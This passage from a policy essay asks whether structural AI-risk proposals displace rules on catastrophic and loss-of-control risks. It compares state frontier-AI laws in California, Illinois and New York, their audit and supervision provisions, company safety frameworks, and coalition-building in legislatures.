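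Illinois then adopted the kind of audit that California had dropped. In the senate's version, large developers must hire an independent auditor every year from 2028, two years earlier than California had planned. The auditor must have no financial interest in the company, and its fee must not depend on the result. Illinois was the first state to require such audits, according to Morrison Foerster.

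Neither state imposed a structural duty on developers, yet one dropped the audit requirement and the other adopted it. Competition from structural duties therefore can't explain the difference. The cause may be lobbying, or a change in opinion during the months between the two laws.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that New York's governor wanted changes to the state's frontier AI bill, objecting in a memorandum that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". If officials find even rules about catastrophic incidents too vague, a duty to preserve human influence over the economy has little chance until someone can say how to measure it. This supports the complaint that structural research is not yet ready for use. It also suggests that structural proposals fail because of their own weaknesses,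 without taking much of anyone's time.

### Supervisors and company frameworks

The states mainly chose bodies that handle emergencies or regulate finance to supervise these laws. California chose its Office of Emergency Services, Illinois its emergency management and homeland security agency, and New York a new office in its Department of Financial Services. A law on automation and wages would more naturally go to a labour department. If separate agencies supervise the two kinds of law, one is less likely to draw attention from the other after it has passed, although the agencies may still compete for the few officials who understand AI.

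Money for supervision isn't always fixed. New York will charge large developers the full cost of running its new office, so it could fund a second set of duties with a similar levy without cutting the budget for the first. But a levy can't create experienced staff. If the office had only ten people who could evaluate a safety framework and sent two of them to study job losses, its work on catastrophic risk would suffer until it found replacements.

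The same laws shape what companies write in their safety policies. All three states define a "frontier AI framework" as a set of protocols for managing catastrophic risks. Companies must describe the thresholds at which a model becomes dangerous, the safeguards they will apply, how they protect model weights from theft, and how they use outside assessors. They may also write about jobs or concentrated power, but these laws don't require it. Google DeepMind's technical safety report made much the same division without legal pressure, setting structural risks aside as unsuited to a single technical solution.

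Legal enforcement might discourage companies from promising more in their frameworks. In New York, a large developer that breaks its own framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A lawyer might therefore advise a company to leave out a promise to keep humans in charge of important decisions, since nobody knows exactly what would count as breaking it. Bad publicity would probably matter more than the penalties, since each is at most 0.6% of annual revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue.

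In a company policy, work on structural risks could in principle crowd out work on concrete ones, since the same safety team may write the whole document. But the law requires the part on concrete risks, so a team short of time would have good reason to cut a voluntary chapter on economic power before a compulsory one on biological weapons.

Advisory reports can cover more subjects because they don't require anyone to act. CDT noted that the 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review written for governments, counted both privacy and environmental harm as systemic risks, while the third draft of the European code made one optional and omitted the other. A wide-ranging report is therefore poor evidence that officials have neglected takeover. It may take up some of its readers' time, but the duties that follow can still be narrow.

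### A crowded agenda or a coalition

Officials with a crowded agenda can give attention to only a fixed number of measures, so a new one pushes out an old one. But when passing a bill depends on building a coalition, each measure brings supporters, and a broader bill can pass when a narrow one would fail.

Suppose a bill on loss of control needs 60 votes and has 55. If adding a public computing cluster wins seven more votes, the bill passes with 62. The structural item has then secured a concrete-risk law that would otherwise have failed, so the displacement rate is negative. If the sponsors instead add a ban on AI ownership of companies and lose 10 votes, the bill fails even if the legislature has plenty of time for it. A critic of structural work should worry about this second case at least as much as about limited legislative time, because a single unpopular clause could defeat a whole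 bill.

CDT's response to the European drafts is a modest sign of coalition. CDT thought the code favoured speculative dangers, but it didn't ask the drafters to weaken the rules on them. It praised the limits on unacceptable risk and the outside assessments, wanted the assessments kept, and asked for the same protection for fundamental rights. Its effort to broaden the code thus gave some support to safeguards against takeover and misuse. Narayanan had noticed a similar mutual benefit in American policy after the 2023 executive order, which Grunewald found covered both present and larger dangers. But CDT did not get what it wanted, and nobody has shown that its support saved any safeguard.

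California's SB 53 is harder to classify. It combined safety duties with whistleblower protections and a computing cluster called CalCompute. This looks like the kind of package that attracts several groups, but the cluster will go ahead only if the legislature funds it separately, and there is no record of how many votes the cluster won for the bill.

Otherwise, the cases fit neither pattern well. Nearly all the binding duties address concrete risks, while structural harms received a few optional examples in Europe and almost nothing in the three states. On a crowded agenda, structural duties would have replaced concrete ones, and in a successful coalition both would have become binding. These results are some evidence against the displacement premise. They also suggest that structural work has had little influence on the law so far, and therefore few opportunities to displace anything there.

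Enacted laws don't show which bills went unwritten for lack of time. Suppose a committee can consider ten AI bills a year. It takes up six on takeover and misuse one year, but only four the next because members want to discuss unemployment. If one strong law on loss of control passes each year, its text will look the same both times, even though two fewer proposals were considered in the second year. Finding the missing two would require committee calendars, withdrawn bills and interviews with the staff who decided what to drop. Even then, unemployment might have reached the agenda because voters were losing their jobs, not because anyone had read research on gradual disempowerment.
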